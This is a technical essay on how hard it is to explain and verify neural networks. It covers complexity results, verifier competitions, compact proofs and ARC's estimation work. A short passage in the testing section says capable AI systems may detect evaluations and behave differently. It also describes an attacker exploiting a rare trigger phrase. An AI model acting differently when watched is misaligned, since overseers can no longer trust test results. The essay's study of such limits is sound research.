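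In 2020, Pablo Barceló and colleagues carried out one of the first studies of how hard such reasons are to find. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) summarises their results. The smallest sufficient reason is Σ₂ᵖ-hard to find for neural networks and NP-hard for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions. The smallest contrastive reason is NP-hard to find for networks but can be found in polynomial time for trees. Adolfi and colleagues later showed that the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard to find even in networks with one hidden layer.

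Barceló and colleagues proposed calling one kind of model more interpretable than another if its explanations take less computation to find. This gives a precise way to compare models, but the ranking depends on the kind of explanation. A linear model gives points for each feature and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose it approves a loan at 7 points, and an applicant has four features worth 5, 3, 2 and 1. Taking the largest first gives 5 + 3 = 8, so those two features are a sufficient reason, meaning they guarantee approval whatever the other features are. No single feature is enough. This method quickly finds a smallest sufficient reason for any linear model, but finding one for a decision tree is NP-hard. Counting how many ways of filling in the remaining features would leave the output unchanged is easy for a decision tree but hard for a linear model.

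### Which restrictions make explanation cheap?

Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, examined ensembles, in which several models vote on the output. Their results and the earlier ones give this comparison:

| Model | Smallest sufficient reason | Smallest contrastive reason |
|---|---|---|
| One linear model | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| One decision tree | NP-complete | polynomial time |
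| Ensemble of linear models or of trees | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete |
| Neural network | Σ₂ᵖ-hard | NP-hard |

The tasks remain hard even when every model in the ensemble has a fixed size. Reducing the number of models helps for trees but not for linear models. With only a few trees, several kinds of explanation can be found in polynomial time. Each path through a tree ends at a leaf that gives a definite answer, and three trees with 100 leaves each have at most a million combinations of leaves. Two linear models are enough to make the tasks hard. The feature that counts most in one may count for little in the other, so we can no longer find an explanation by choosing the most important features first.

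Neural networks can also be easier to explain if their features don't interact. In a neural additive model, a separate small network processes each feature, and the output depends on the sum of the results. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that the number of verification queries needed to find the smallest sufficient reason for such a model grows at most linearly with the number of features. A verification query asks whether any permitted change to the input could change the output. For general networks, answering each query is NP-hard, although the programs that do this have improved rapidly.

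Additive models can't represent facts such as "this drug is dangerous only with alcohol". Refaeli and colleagues proved that the task becomes Σ₂ᵖ-hard again once features may interact in groups of some fixed size. They found that it becomes manageable if the interactions are sparse, with limited overlap between groups, or if a stricter definition of sufficiency treats each group separately.

Suppose the score is the sum of two parts, one depending on features 1 and 2 and the other on features 2 and 3, and a positive score means "yes". With features 1 and 3 fixed, the parts are −2 and 3 if feature 2 is 0, and 3 and −2 if it is 1. The score is 1 either way, so features 1 and 3 are a sufficient reason. The stricter definition lets each part use its own value of feature 2. The worst case is then −2 − 2 = −4, so features 1 and 3 don't qualify. Any reason that meets the stricter definition is still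 correct, but it may include more features than necessary. In experiments on nine benchmarks, the two approaches gave smaller explanations than the usual algorithms, and the models were more accurate than purely additive ones.

Bassan and colleagues found that explaining many inputs at once can be easier than explaining one, which seems to contradict the results on circuits. In their work, a reason needs to hold only with some probability, not with certainty. Suppose a bank rejects only applicants who have debts and no job, and that all four combinations are equally common. For an applicant with debts and a job, whom the bank approves, the chance that a random applicant gets the same decision is 3/4. If we fix the debts, that chance falls to 1/2. Because adding a feature can make an explanation worse, we can't find a minimal explanation by deleting features one at a time and stopping when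 no single deletion works. Averaged over all applicants, however, the chance of getting the same decision rises from 0.625 to 0.75 when we fix the debts. Bassan and colleagues prove that this average never falls when we add a feature, so deleting features one at a time does find a minimal explanation. Given a fixed dataset, this takes polynomial time for any model, including a neural network.

The apparent contradiction comes from two meanings of "global". Bassan and colleagues use it to mean averaged over a dataset, but a claim about a circuit is global only if it holds for every possible input. By that standard, their explanations are local claims about a long list of inputs. They take little computation to find partly because they don't have to hold for inputs outside the dataset.

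All these easy cases involve either a restriction on what the model can represent or a less demanding kind of explanation. None of the restricted models resembles a language model, in which the meaning of one word can depend on any other. Even the smallest sufficient reason leaves out how the model gets from the features to the output, which is what mechanistic interpretability tries to find out.

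### Does hard mean hopeless?

Adolfi and colleagues say that their results "should not paralyze efforts to interpret neural network models". NP-hardness concerns the worst case. The networks in the proofs are built to encode particular graphs, and training may never produce anything like them.

Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis by arguing that we know too little about trained networks to assume anything better. They accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but think the evidence is against it, because existing methods give inconsistent results and often find circuits that aren't faithful. This evidence seems weak, because poor results could also come from poor methods or from tests that many different circuits pass. Nobody has shown that trained networks contain the hard cases.

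Redundancy in a network would make a circuit easier to find, because a rough method is more likely to succeed if many circuits produce the same behaviour. But those circuits would be competing explanations, as they were for the XOR networks of Méloux and colleagues, and it would be harder to say which one explains the behaviour.

SAT solvers are another reason for hope, because a computer can efficiently translate an NP-complete search into a list of logical rules that a solver can take as input. Adolfi and colleagues suggest trying this for sufficient circuits, ablation and patching on given inputs. They do not report an experiment, and the list for a network with billions of weights would be enormous. The translation also doesn't carry over to finding circuits that are sufficient for every input, a problem that is probably outside NP.

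Adolfi and colleagues' definitions may also be stricter than researchers need. Most of the tasks require the circuit to give exactly the same output as the network, while people who study language models usually accept a close match on average. They leave to future work whether allowing some error in the output makes the search easier. Until that is known, the hardness results are a good reason to distrust any claim that a fast method can find the smallest circuit for every network, but not a reason to stop looking for circuits in a particular model.

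### What is left without the exponential time hypothesis

The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) in October 2026 doesn't affect the NP-hardness results, because they depend only on P and NP being different. Some of the circuit proofs start from Vertex Cover. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* notes that the new algorithms solve this problem in subexponential time, which is still far slower than polynomial time.

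The W[1]-hardness results also remain theorems, but one of the main reasons for taking them as a sign of difficulty is gone. They show that finding circuits is at least as hard as finding cliques. This rules out a fixed-parameter method for circuits only if there is none for cliques, an assumption written FPT ≠ W[1]. ETH implies this assumption, so anyone who believed ETH had to believe it too. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, explains that the assumption isn't known to imply ETH, so as far as anyone knows it can still be true although ETH is false. The obvious way to apply the new algorithms to cliques is to translate the problem into a list of logical rules, but this gives no fixed-parameter method because the list has too many rules, even though it has few switches.

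Even so, it is reasonable to be a little less confident in the assumption about cliques than before. The refutation of ETH showed that M[1], a class contained in W[1], is fixed-parameter tractable. The assumption is now supported mainly by decades of failed attempts to find a better method, and ETH had the same kind of support.

The loss of ETH also makes the results less precise. ETH implied that the exponent of n for finding a clique of size k must grow roughly in proportion to k. FPT ≠ W[1] implies only that no single exponent works for every k, which would allow a method that takes n^√k steps. For 1,000 people and k = 20, that is about 3 × 10^13 steps instead of 10^60, which a laboratory could easily run. Molter describes a new hypothesis, proposed by Szeider, that would rule out such a method, but it is a stronger assumption about cliques and no one has proved it.

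Brunner and colleagues give a rule that recovers an almost exponential bound in terms of the size of the network. Assuming the Satisfiability Hypothesis, the rule converts a proof of NP-hardness into a lower limit on running time. Applied to the circuit proof that starts from Vertex Cover, it implies that, for any fixed ε > 0, no method finds the smallest sufficient circuit of every network with N neurons in 2^(N^(1−ε)) steps. The refutation makes no difference to anyone searching for a circuit today, because the new algorithms bring no advantage at sizes a computer can store.

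## How much does it cost to prove that an explanation holds for every input?

A proof about a network can cover inputs nobody has run the network on. Programs called neural network verifiers look for such proofs using only the weights, with no explanation of how the network works. Compact proofs use such an explanation to reduce the computation required.

### What a verifier does

A verifier takes a network, a range of permitted inputs and a condition that the output should meet. For example, the network might classify road signs, the inputs might be all images close to a particular photograph, and the condition might be that the answer is still "stop". The verifier tries to prove that the condition holds for every permitted input, or to find one that violates it, called a counterexample. If it runs out of time first, we still don't know whether the condition holds.

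The range usually contains infinitely many inputs, so the verifier has to calculate with ranges instead of single values. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, two neurons each pass on x, and the output is the first minus the second. The output is always 0. But a program that calculates each neuron's range separately gets 0 to 1 for both, and therefore −1 to 1 for the output. That range is too wide to prove that the output stays below 0.6. If the program splits the inputs at x = 0.5 and treats each half separately, it gets −0.5 to 0.5 for the output in both halves, which proves that the output stays below 0.6.

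The best verifiers also track how neurons depend on the input, so they would solve this example without splitting. On harder problems they have to split too, often according to whether a particular neuron is active. Splitting on n neurons can produce up to 2^n cases.

### Rules about switches, written as a network

Adolfi and colleagues studied ReLU networks, in which each neuron outputs 0 instead of a negative result. Deciding whether a counterexample exists for one of these networks is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because a computer can check a counterexample by running the network once, and it is NP-hard because any 3-SAT problem can be turned into a question about a ReLU network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes test networks of this kind, with one hidden neuron for each rule and two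 for each switch.

One way to build such a network is to let each input stand for a switch, with 0 for off and 1 for on. One rule might be that switch 5 must be off unless switch 2 or switch 9 is on. A neuron that computes x₅ − x₂ − x₉ outputs 1 if the switches break this rule and 0 if they obey it. Adding up the outputs of the neurons for all the rules gives the number of broken rules.

The inputs could also take values such as 0.5, which mean nothing for a switch. Two more neurons for each switch exclude these values. One outputs x, and the other outputs 2x − 1, or 0 when that is negative. The first output minus the second is 0 when x is 0 or 1, and positive in between. Some input then makes both totals zero exactly when the switches can obey every rule.

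As with circuits, this is a worst-case result. In the 2026 competition, four verifiers gave the right answer for all 100 test networks of this kind, with a time limit that averaged about 100 seconds per network. The networks encoded random lists of rules about up to 100 switches.

### What verifiers could do in 2026

The VNN-COMP competition has compared verifiers every year since 2020. In July 2026 the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, slightly more than GPT-2 small. The two best verifiers also settled 20 of 21 problems on image generators with up to 68 million parameters, but only five input numbers could vary in those problems, each within a small range.

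The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN settled only 38 of 60 problems on some image classifiers for which the designer had deliberately included hard cases. Verifiers have also improved a great deal. One older set of problems concerns networks with 300 neurons that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Verifiers originally took seconds to days on each problem and never finished some. In 2026 three verifiers settled all 186, with a limit of under two minutes per problem.

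Most of the image problems concern small regions around particular images, but a few other problems cover every permitted input. In twelve of these, the task was to determine whether a safety condition holds in every state of a controlled system, and three verifiers settled all twelve. The networks in those twelve problems had two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters. The set designed to test transformers used ones with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters.

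Proofs are valuable partly because tests can miss counterexamples. In some problems, the organisers placed counterexamples where the standard search method was unlikely to find them. A deliberately simple verifier that relied on this method found none of them, while α,β-CROWN found 45. Cryptographers have shown, under standard assumptions, that a network can have properties that no feasible test reveals.

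Verifiers also make mistakes. In the main track, the judges marked as incorrect one answer from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. For now, anyone who relies on a verifier's result that a condition holds has to trust the program. Ladner and colleagues hope the competition will eventually require proofs of such results that a separate program could check.

### Circuits with certificates

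Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used the verifier α,β-CROWN to find circuits that provably match a network throughout a region of inputs. They feed the network and the circuit the same input and use the verifier to check whether the outputs can ever differ by more than a chosen tolerance within that region. Starting with the whole network, they consider one component at a time and delete it only if the verifier can prove that what remains is still within the tolerance.

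One of Hadad and colleagues' networks recognises handwritten digits and has 31 neurons and 10,479 parameters. Each certificate covers every input that differs from one of three chosen images by at most 0.01 in each pixel value. They compared certifying candidate circuits with testing them only on the three images. Testing took a third of a second and left 12.6 neurons on average, but only 19% of the resulting circuits stayed within the tolerance for all of the inputs a certificate would cover. Using the verifier at every step took about ten minutes and left 15.8 neurons, and every resulting circuit stayed within the tolerance for all of these inputs. Finding a certified circuit in the largest of their four networks, which had 72 components, took about 50 minutes.

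These certificates cover infinitely many inputs, but all those inputs are near three images. When Hadad and colleagues allowed pixel values to change by 0.05, the certified circuits kept 28.8 of the 31 neurons on average, which hardly simplifies the network. The network may need that many neurons across the wider region. The verifier may also have run out of time on some harmless deletions, since each query was limited to 45 seconds.

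Researchers usually set deleted components to zero or to their average value. Hadad and colleagues also certified circuits under the stricter requirement that they work with the deleted components set to any values that inputs in a given region can produce. Under this requirement, the method could delete both cancelling nodes in Niels and Iván's example, because each node's output is constant and a deleted node would keep that value.

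More generally, suppose the region includes all the inputs the circuit has to handle, and the deleted components may take values from different inputs at once. Hadad and colleagues prove that adding a component to a working circuit then never breaks it. Deleting components one at a time therefore leads to a circuit from which no group of components can be removed without breaking it, though a different, smaller circuit might exist.

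For the digit network, they could sometimes find a circuit of the smallest possible size, which is NP-hard in general. They listed groups of up to three neurons where removing the whole group makes the network fail. Any working circuit must contain at least one neuron from each group, which sets a lower limit on its size. In some runs, a certified circuit was exactly this size.

### One layer of GPT-2 at a time

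Verifiers can't yet handle a whole language model, so Ladner and Althoff applied them to single layers in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). They examined sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a small number of active "features". Researchers label the features and use them to describe what the model is doing, but that description can't be more accurate than the reconstruction.

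For each test sentence, Ladner and Althoff replaced words with synonyms, collected the resulting activations, and used the verifier to bound the autoencoder's largest error anywhere in a region containing them. At layer 1 of GPT-2, they could typically certify that no reconstructed activation was off by more than 1. This is a weak guarantee because the changes in wording shifted the model's own activations by similar amounts. The bounds were worse in later layers, at least partly because the actual errors were larger there, as a search for bad cases showed.

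Retraining the layer 6 autoencoder to keep the verifier's bound small reduced the certified error by about 90%. But of the 20 most active features for a sentence, only two or three were certain to remain in the top 20 when the wording changed. Ladner and Althoff think GPT-2 itself is probably responsible, because replacing one word with a synonym changed its next-token prediction 21% of the time.

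Certifying the whole model would require showing that everything one layer can output lies within the region certified for the next. At layer 6, the certified regions are still about five times too small. Until someone closes this gap, the certificates cover how well each autoencoder matches its layer near some sampled activations, but not how it behaves on every rewording of a sentence.

### Compact proofs

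Gross and colleagues introduced compact proofs using small transformers that output the largest of four numbers. They prove that a network's average accuracy over all possible inputs is at least some number b, which should be as high as possible.

Each proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain calculation never overstates the accuracy of any network with this design. The second is the calculation itself, carried out on the weights of a particular network. The argument is short and only has to be written once, so the work a proof takes is roughly the number of operations in the calculation.

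Proving that a network's accuracy is at least 0 takes no work, while finding its exact accuracy by running every input takes the most computation. To get a useful bound with less computation, the calculation has to leave out some details, and an explanation of the network suggests which ones. Because the proof assumes the worst case for whatever it leaves out, a wrong explanation can make the bound lower but not false.

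Gross and colleagues worked out their explanation on one network and turned it into 102 proof strategies: brute force, one "cubic" strategy, and 100 that need less computation and combine different shortcuts. They applied the strategies to 151 networks with the same design, trained from different random starting points. Some of the results, averaged over those networks, are below. Here v is the vocabulary size, k is the input length and d is the width of the network.

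| Proof | Growth of cost | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | v^(k+1) × k × d | 2^47 | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | v³ × k² | 2^25 | 0.953 |
| Sub-cubic | v² × k² + v² × d | 2^21 | 0.702 |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick described below | v² × k² + v² × d | 2^21 | 0.349 |

The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. That gap is still much larger than the networks' actual error rate. The networks get about 13,000 of the 16.8 million inputs wrong on average, while the cubic proof guarantees only that they get no more than about 790,000 wrong. The sub-cubic proof raises that limit to five million.

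### From 16.8 million inputs to 87,360 triples

The cubic proof relies on two facts about these networks. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and the attention head outputs a weighted average of what the individual numbers contribute.

Suppose the input is 50, 20, 31, 7. The network can give a wrong answer, such as 31, only if that answer scores higher than the correct answer, 50. If we ignore the order of the numbers, each one adds an amount for or against the wrong answer that depends only on that number and on the last number, 7. If 50 contributes −10, 20 contributes 2, 31 contributes 4 and 7 contributes 1, the total is −3. Because the total is negative, the network does not answer 31.

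The total is −5 for the simpler input 50, 20, 20, 7 and −1 for 50, 31, 31, 7. The original total of −3 is the average of these two. This relationship holds whatever the contributions are, so if the wrong answer loses on both simpler inputs, it must also lose on the original. We therefore only need to check inputs made up of a largest number, a last number and one other number, which may be repeated.

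With a vocabulary of 64, there are 87,360 ways to choose these three numbers so that the largest is at least as large as the last and larger than the other. Each choice splits into only a few cases, according to how often the other number appears. Because position has a small effect, the proof uses the worst ordering in each case. It also uses tables of attention and output scores calculated in advance, so checking a case takes a few operations instead of a full run of the network.

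The proof understates the network's accuracy because it counts an input as a failure whenever the network fails on any of the simpler inputs that input depends on. In the example, if the network failed on 50, 31, 31, 7, the proof would also count 50, 20, 31, 7 as a failure, even if the network got it right.

### From triples to pairs

The sub-cubic proof uses more of the explanation. The head attends so much more to larger numbers that a number five below the largest typically gets less than 1/400 as much attention as the largest, so its exact value makes little difference. Instead of checking every possible other number, the proof treats all sufficiently small ones as if they did as much damage as the worst of them. That leaves only 2,080 pairs of a largest and a last number to check.

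Another shortcut applies to the direct path, by which the last number affects the output without passing through the attention head. Checking this effect for every combination of largest number, last number and possible answer would take 64³ = 262,144 steps. The proof instead finds the worst effect that any last number could have on each answer, then combines these results with each largest number. Each stage takes 64² = 4,096 steps. But the proof may combine worst cases that could never occur together, such as one that requires the last number to be 3 and another that requires it to be 40.

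Gross and colleagues recover some of this lost accuracy with an averaging trick. Suppose we want the smallest possible value of f(x, y) + g(y, z), but can look at only two of the variables at a time. Let f be 0 when y = 0 and 10 when y = 1. Let g be 10 when y = 0 and 0 when y = 1, plus or minus 1 depending on z. The smallest possible total is 9. If we minimize each function separately, we get 0 + (−1) = −1, because we have used y = 0 for f and y = 1 for g.

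The trick is to move the average of g for each value of y into f. The new f is then 10 for every y, and the rest of g is never below −1, so the lower bound is 9. The trick helps when a quantity varies a lot with one variable and only slightly with another, and the explanation of the network shows where this happens. Without the trick, the proved accuracy falls from 0.702 to 0.349.

### How the cost grows

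Each extra number in the input multiplies the number of operations brute force needs by more than 64. For the cubic proof, the number of operations grows only with k², so a fifth number multiplies it by 25/16, or about 1.6. For ten numbers, the cubic proof would need about 210 million operations, which would take a fifth of a millisecond on a machine that would need more than 700,000 years for brute force. Gross and colleagues also tested their method on 604 other networks, with inputs of different lengths.

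The cubic proof is more sensitive to vocabulary size, and doubling v multiplies the number of steps by 8. Even so, for a network of the same design with a vocabulary of 100,000 and inputs of 1,000 tokens, the proof would take v³ × k² = 10^21 steps. At 10^18 operations a second, that would take about 17 minutes, or a few hours if each step needed several operations. An explanation could therefore make a global proof feasible for a network of this size, which brute force never will.

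However, the proof depends on the network having a single attention layer. Real language models have many, along with layers of ordinary neurons, and the averaging argument about 50, 20, 31, 7 doesn't apply to them. The formula also gives only how much computation the proof takes, and the resulting bound on accuracy might be too low to be useful.

### Does a shorter proof mean better understanding?

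Gross and colleagues measure how much a proof leaves unexplained by counting the numbers still needed to describe the network's behaviour, assuming the structure used in the proof is right. They call this count the proof's unexplained dimensionality. Brute force assumes no structure, so it needs a score for each of 64 answers on each of 2^24 inputs, or 2^30 numbers. The cubic proof treats the network as a few tables, mainly three with 64 × 64 entries each, and leaves about 2^14 numbers unexplained. The sub-cubic proofs leave between 2^12 and 2^13.

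Across the strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer numbers unexplained. But the network has only 8,320 weights, and by this measure even the proofs that use the most understanding leave at least about half that many numbers unexplained. One reason is that Gross and colleagues never found a short account of how the network copies a number to the output. They know that it does, but the proofs have to work through the whole table to confirm it.

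Proofs also gave higher bounds on networks that matched the explanation more closely. The explanation assumes that attention depends only on the size of the number attended to. This pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest in the attention scores, but the ratio varies between networks. For the proof strategy where the trend was clearest, differences in this ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in the bounds.

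*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to score any explanation of a network's mechanism. A higher bound indicates that the explanation is accurate, and a proof that needs less computation indicates that it is simple. This makes it harder to hide complexity in the map between an algorithm and a network, because the proof has to include whatever computation the map requires. However, the score is hard to interpret on its own. The averaging trick doubled the proved accuracy without changing the explanation of what the network does, so a low bound may reflect a clumsy proof as much as a poor explanation. The score would also be of little help in choosing among the thousands of explanations for the XOR network, because brute force needs only four runs there and no explanation could save much computation.

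### Errors that compound

The most serious obstacle Gross and colleagues found is what they call compounding structureless error. An explanation usually accounts for the main pattern in each part of a network and leaves a small remainder that looks like noise. In practice these remainders partly cancel, but unless that can be shown, a proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine.

The worst-case error can be much larger than the typical error. If we add 1,000 errors of size 1 with random signs, the total is typically about 32. In the worst case they all have the same sign, and the total is 1,000. If a proof overstates the error by a factor of 30 in this way at each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, it overstates the final error by a factor of about 5 × 10^17. The resulting bound is vacuous, meaning it would hold for any network.

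Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with only one layer. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, or tables of weights. They tried keeping only the main pattern in each matrix and bounding the remainders separately. The bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof established nothing useful about accuracy. They could avoid this by multiplying the matrices out and measuring the remainder directly, which takes little computation for a vocabulary of 64. In a deeper network, the corresponding step could mean running the network on a huge number of inputs.

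Gross and colleagues speculate that in many cases there is no short, understandable reason why the errors don't build up. A network might then be accurate on almost every input even though no compact proof of its accuracy exists. They suggest that researchers may have to settle for heuristic arguments, which estimate how errors typically combine instead of allowing for the worst case.

### Larger tasks and automatic proofs

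Other researchers have since applied the method to harder tasks. *Evaluating Explanations* cites Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that there are now non-vacuous proofs for a transformer trained on modular addition (addition on a clock face) and for networks trained on group operations. A group operation is a more general rule for combining things, such as doing one rearrangement of a set of cards after another. In these cases too, more detailed explanations gave better bounds. Mathematicians can still describe these tasks exactly, so researchers had a good idea of what kind of explanation to look for.

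*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* identifies the need to write each proof by hand as the main obstacle to applying the method to larger models. AI may make the proofs easier to write. Two people at Stony Brook University used the AI coding tool Claude Code to build a verifier, vibecheck, in two months, and it came second in VNN-COMP 2026. But errors would still compound, so a proof for a large model would also need an explanation that leaves very little out.

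*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* proposes deriving the proof from a sparse crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but can describe several layers with one set of features. The proof would be simplest if each neuron depended on only one feature at a time. Crosscoders trained with an extra penalty came closer to this, keeping a significant share of the model's performance even when each neuron could use only its top feature for each input.

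## What can be known about a network without a full proof?

Verifiers and compact proofs can't yet handle a whole language model, so anyone who wants to know how often such a model fails needs other evidence. They can test the model on random inputs or estimate its behaviour from the weights without proving the estimate. A weak computer can also check some narrower claims with help from a powerful one.

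### What clean tests can show

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of inputs. A test on one randomly chosen input passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is large enough to make this probability less than 5%, a clean run would be surprising, and we reject that value of p. The largest value we can't reject satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons for complications they haven't yet seen, when n is more than 30. A surgeon who has seen no complications in 100 patients can say with 95% confidence that the risk is at most about 3%.

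The rule doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of possible inputs. A language model has 10^5000 possible inputs of 1,000 tokens, yet 3,000 tests without a failure are enough to bound its failure rate at one in a thousand. The tests must be independent, they must come from the same distribution as the inputs the model will receive in use, and someone must be able to recognise a failure.

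Rare failures are much harder to rule out. If a model fails once in a billion inputs, a million tests have only a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. If they find none, the resulting bound on the failure rate is three in a million, which is 3,000 times the true rate. To lower the bound to one in a billion, a laboratory would need three billion tests without a failure, and a model that fails at that rate has only a 5% chance of passing them all. A service that answers a billion requests a day would fail this way about once a day.

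The bound also applies only to the distribution that the test inputs came from. Suppose the model always fails when the input contains a certain phrase, and one test input in a billion contains it. An attacker who discovers the phrase can make the model fail on every request. If no input becomes more than R times as common, the failure rate can rise by at most a factor of R. But R is hard to limit for a model that the public can use, and it has no limit if people send inputs the tests could never have included.

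A capable model may also behave differently when it detects a test. *Returning to ARC* (2026), by the executive director of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit working on AI safety theory, states that current AI systems already detect when people are evaluating them.

### Presuming independence

A heuristic argument could cover rarer failures because it uses the weights, and unlike a proof it doesn't have to allow for the worst way small errors could combine. It treats quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) studies this assumption and how to formalise heuristic reasoning in mathematics (AXRP podcast interview with Xu, 2023).

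Twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, are a standard example. Near a large number n, about one number in ln n is prime. If we presume that n and n + 2 are prime independently of each other, the chance that both are prime is about 1/(ln n)². Adding up these chances for numbers below a million gives an estimate of roughly 6,200 pairs, but there are 8,169.

The two events are connected. If n is a prime greater than 2, it is odd, so n + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. But knowing that 3 doesn't divide n makes it more likely that 3 divides n + 2, which lowers the chance by a quarter. Making the same correction for every prime multiplies the original estimate by about 1.32. The new prediction is about 8,250, within 1% of the actual count, though the argument doesn't prove that it had to be so close.

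### From weights to an estimate

The same approach can estimate a network's average output without running the network on any input. Suppose the inputs x₁ and x₂ are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A neuron that adds 0.6x₁ and 0.8x₂ gets a total with mean 0 and variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. If the neuron then replaces negative totals with 0, its output has a mean of about 0.40 and a variance of about 0.34. We can use these figures to make similar estimates for the next layer, and so on up to the output.

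Presuming independence can also produce large errors here. If two neurons always output the same value and the next neuron subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0, but an estimate that treats the two as independent gives it a variance of 0.68. Tracking the covariance of each pair of neurons, which measures how the two neurons vary together, corrects this error.

Larger groups can also have connections that don't show up in any pair. Statisticians measure these with cumulants. First-order cumulants are means, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and higher orders describe connections among three or more quantities. A layer of 256 neurons has 32,640 pairs and about 2.8 million groups of three, so tracking higher orders takes more computation. The method ignores the connections it doesn't track, apart from a few corrections.

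ARC calls such estimates "mechanistic", although it has no formal definition of the word. ARC's overview *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* illustrates how they differ from sampling by estimating what share of the numbers up to 2^30 have an even number of prime factors. Suppose we check 1,000 of them at random and find that 520 do. Sampling gives an estimate of 52%. A mechanistic estimate can start from the presumption that the split is even. Under that presumption, the numbers we checked tell us nothing about the rest, so we correct the estimate only for those 1,000 and get 50.000002%. The presumption is a good one here, because the Riemann hypothesis implies that for numbers up to N the even and odd counts differ by not much more than √N.

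ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes a "matching sampling principle", which is roughly the conjecture that for every type of network there is a mechanistic estimator that does at least as well as sampling in the same amount of time. The estimator may use an explanation of the particular network, as long as the explanation is at most about the length of the list of weights. ARC expects that people won't be able to read many of these explanations.

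### Does reading the weights beat sampling?

The talk *Low probability estimation* (2025) describes ARC's first tests of such methods, on rare outputs of small transformers with one to four layers. Gabriel Wu, a former ARC intern, reports in a thesis that methods that extrapolate from the model's activations beat ordinary sampling, but that importance sampling did best. Importance sampling chooses inputs that are more likely to cause the rare output, then corrects for that choice. A failing input that is 1,000 times as common in the tests as in ordinary use counts as a thousandth of a failure. Importance sampling still requires running the model, so the best results in these tests did not come from reading the weights alone.

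Results for untrained networks are better. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) tracks cumulants to estimate the average output of multi-layer perceptrons with random weights. In networks with 256 neurons per layer, sampling needed around 1,000 times as much arithmetic as this method to reach the same accuracy with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as much with four. With eight, the method did worse than sampling when it tracked fourth-order cumulants.

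Wu and colleagues also proved that, for a fixed number of layers and high enough accuracy, the advantage over sampling grows in proportion to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, and its result holds only asymptotically. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method is often slower than sampling on a real computer because ARC has not seriously tried to optimise the code.

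For rare events, the cumulant method was used to estimate how often an output neuron's total would exceed 3, with about as much arithmetic as 5,695 runs of the network. Sampling with that many runs is worse than guessing zero for probabilities below about 1 in 5,700. The cumulant method was typically off by less than 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller, or about two in a million. It beat the alternatives down to about two in a hundred million, which is still 20 times as likely as a one-in-a-billion failure.

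In 2026 ARC and the company AIcrowd ran a contest to improve on these methods. Contestants had to estimate the average outputs of random networks using a limited amount of arithmetic, and they could use sampling, the weights or both. The networks in Phase 1 had 32 layers of 256 neurons. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations on sampling. For example, some contestants spread their test inputs as evenly as possible instead of choosing them at random.

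A contestant called jamesrahenry measured how deep a network must be before sampling outperforms the weight-reading method. In networks 64 neurons wide, this happened at about 24 layers, but at a width of 1,024 it had not happened by 48. The Phase 1 networks were almost exactly at the point where the two methods tie.

The organisers then changed the networks to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, which favours reading the weights. On these networks, 504aldo's *Everything we tried* reports a combined score for error and computation about 200 times better than that of pure sampling. So reading the weights can beat sampling by a wide margin, but only for some shapes of network.

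All of these networks had random weights and did nothing useful. Training can create connections among many neurons at once, and a method that tracks only low-order cumulants would miss them. ARC hopes to give an estimator "advice" about which connections matter and to update that advice at each step of training, but it has not yet shown that this works for a deep trained network.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

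ARC's hope that such advice exists depends on the idea that very unlikely patterns happen for a reason. According to *Returning to ARC*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls this the "no coincidence principle". In 2025 ARC turned it into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which rearrange strings of bits without losing any information.

If a circuit takes 3n bits and outputs 3n bits, 2^(2n) of its possible inputs end in n zeros. A random circuit should send about one in 2^n of these to an output that also ends in n zeros, which would be about a million inputs for n = 20. The chance that it sends none of them to such an output is roughly e^(−1,000,000), so if we found a circuit like this, we would expect its design to explain why.

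The conjecture is that some polynomial-time checker V, given a circuit C and a piece of advice π, has two properties:

- For every circuit with no such input, there is some π of polynomial length that makes V accept.
- For at least 99% of random circuits, no π makes V accept.

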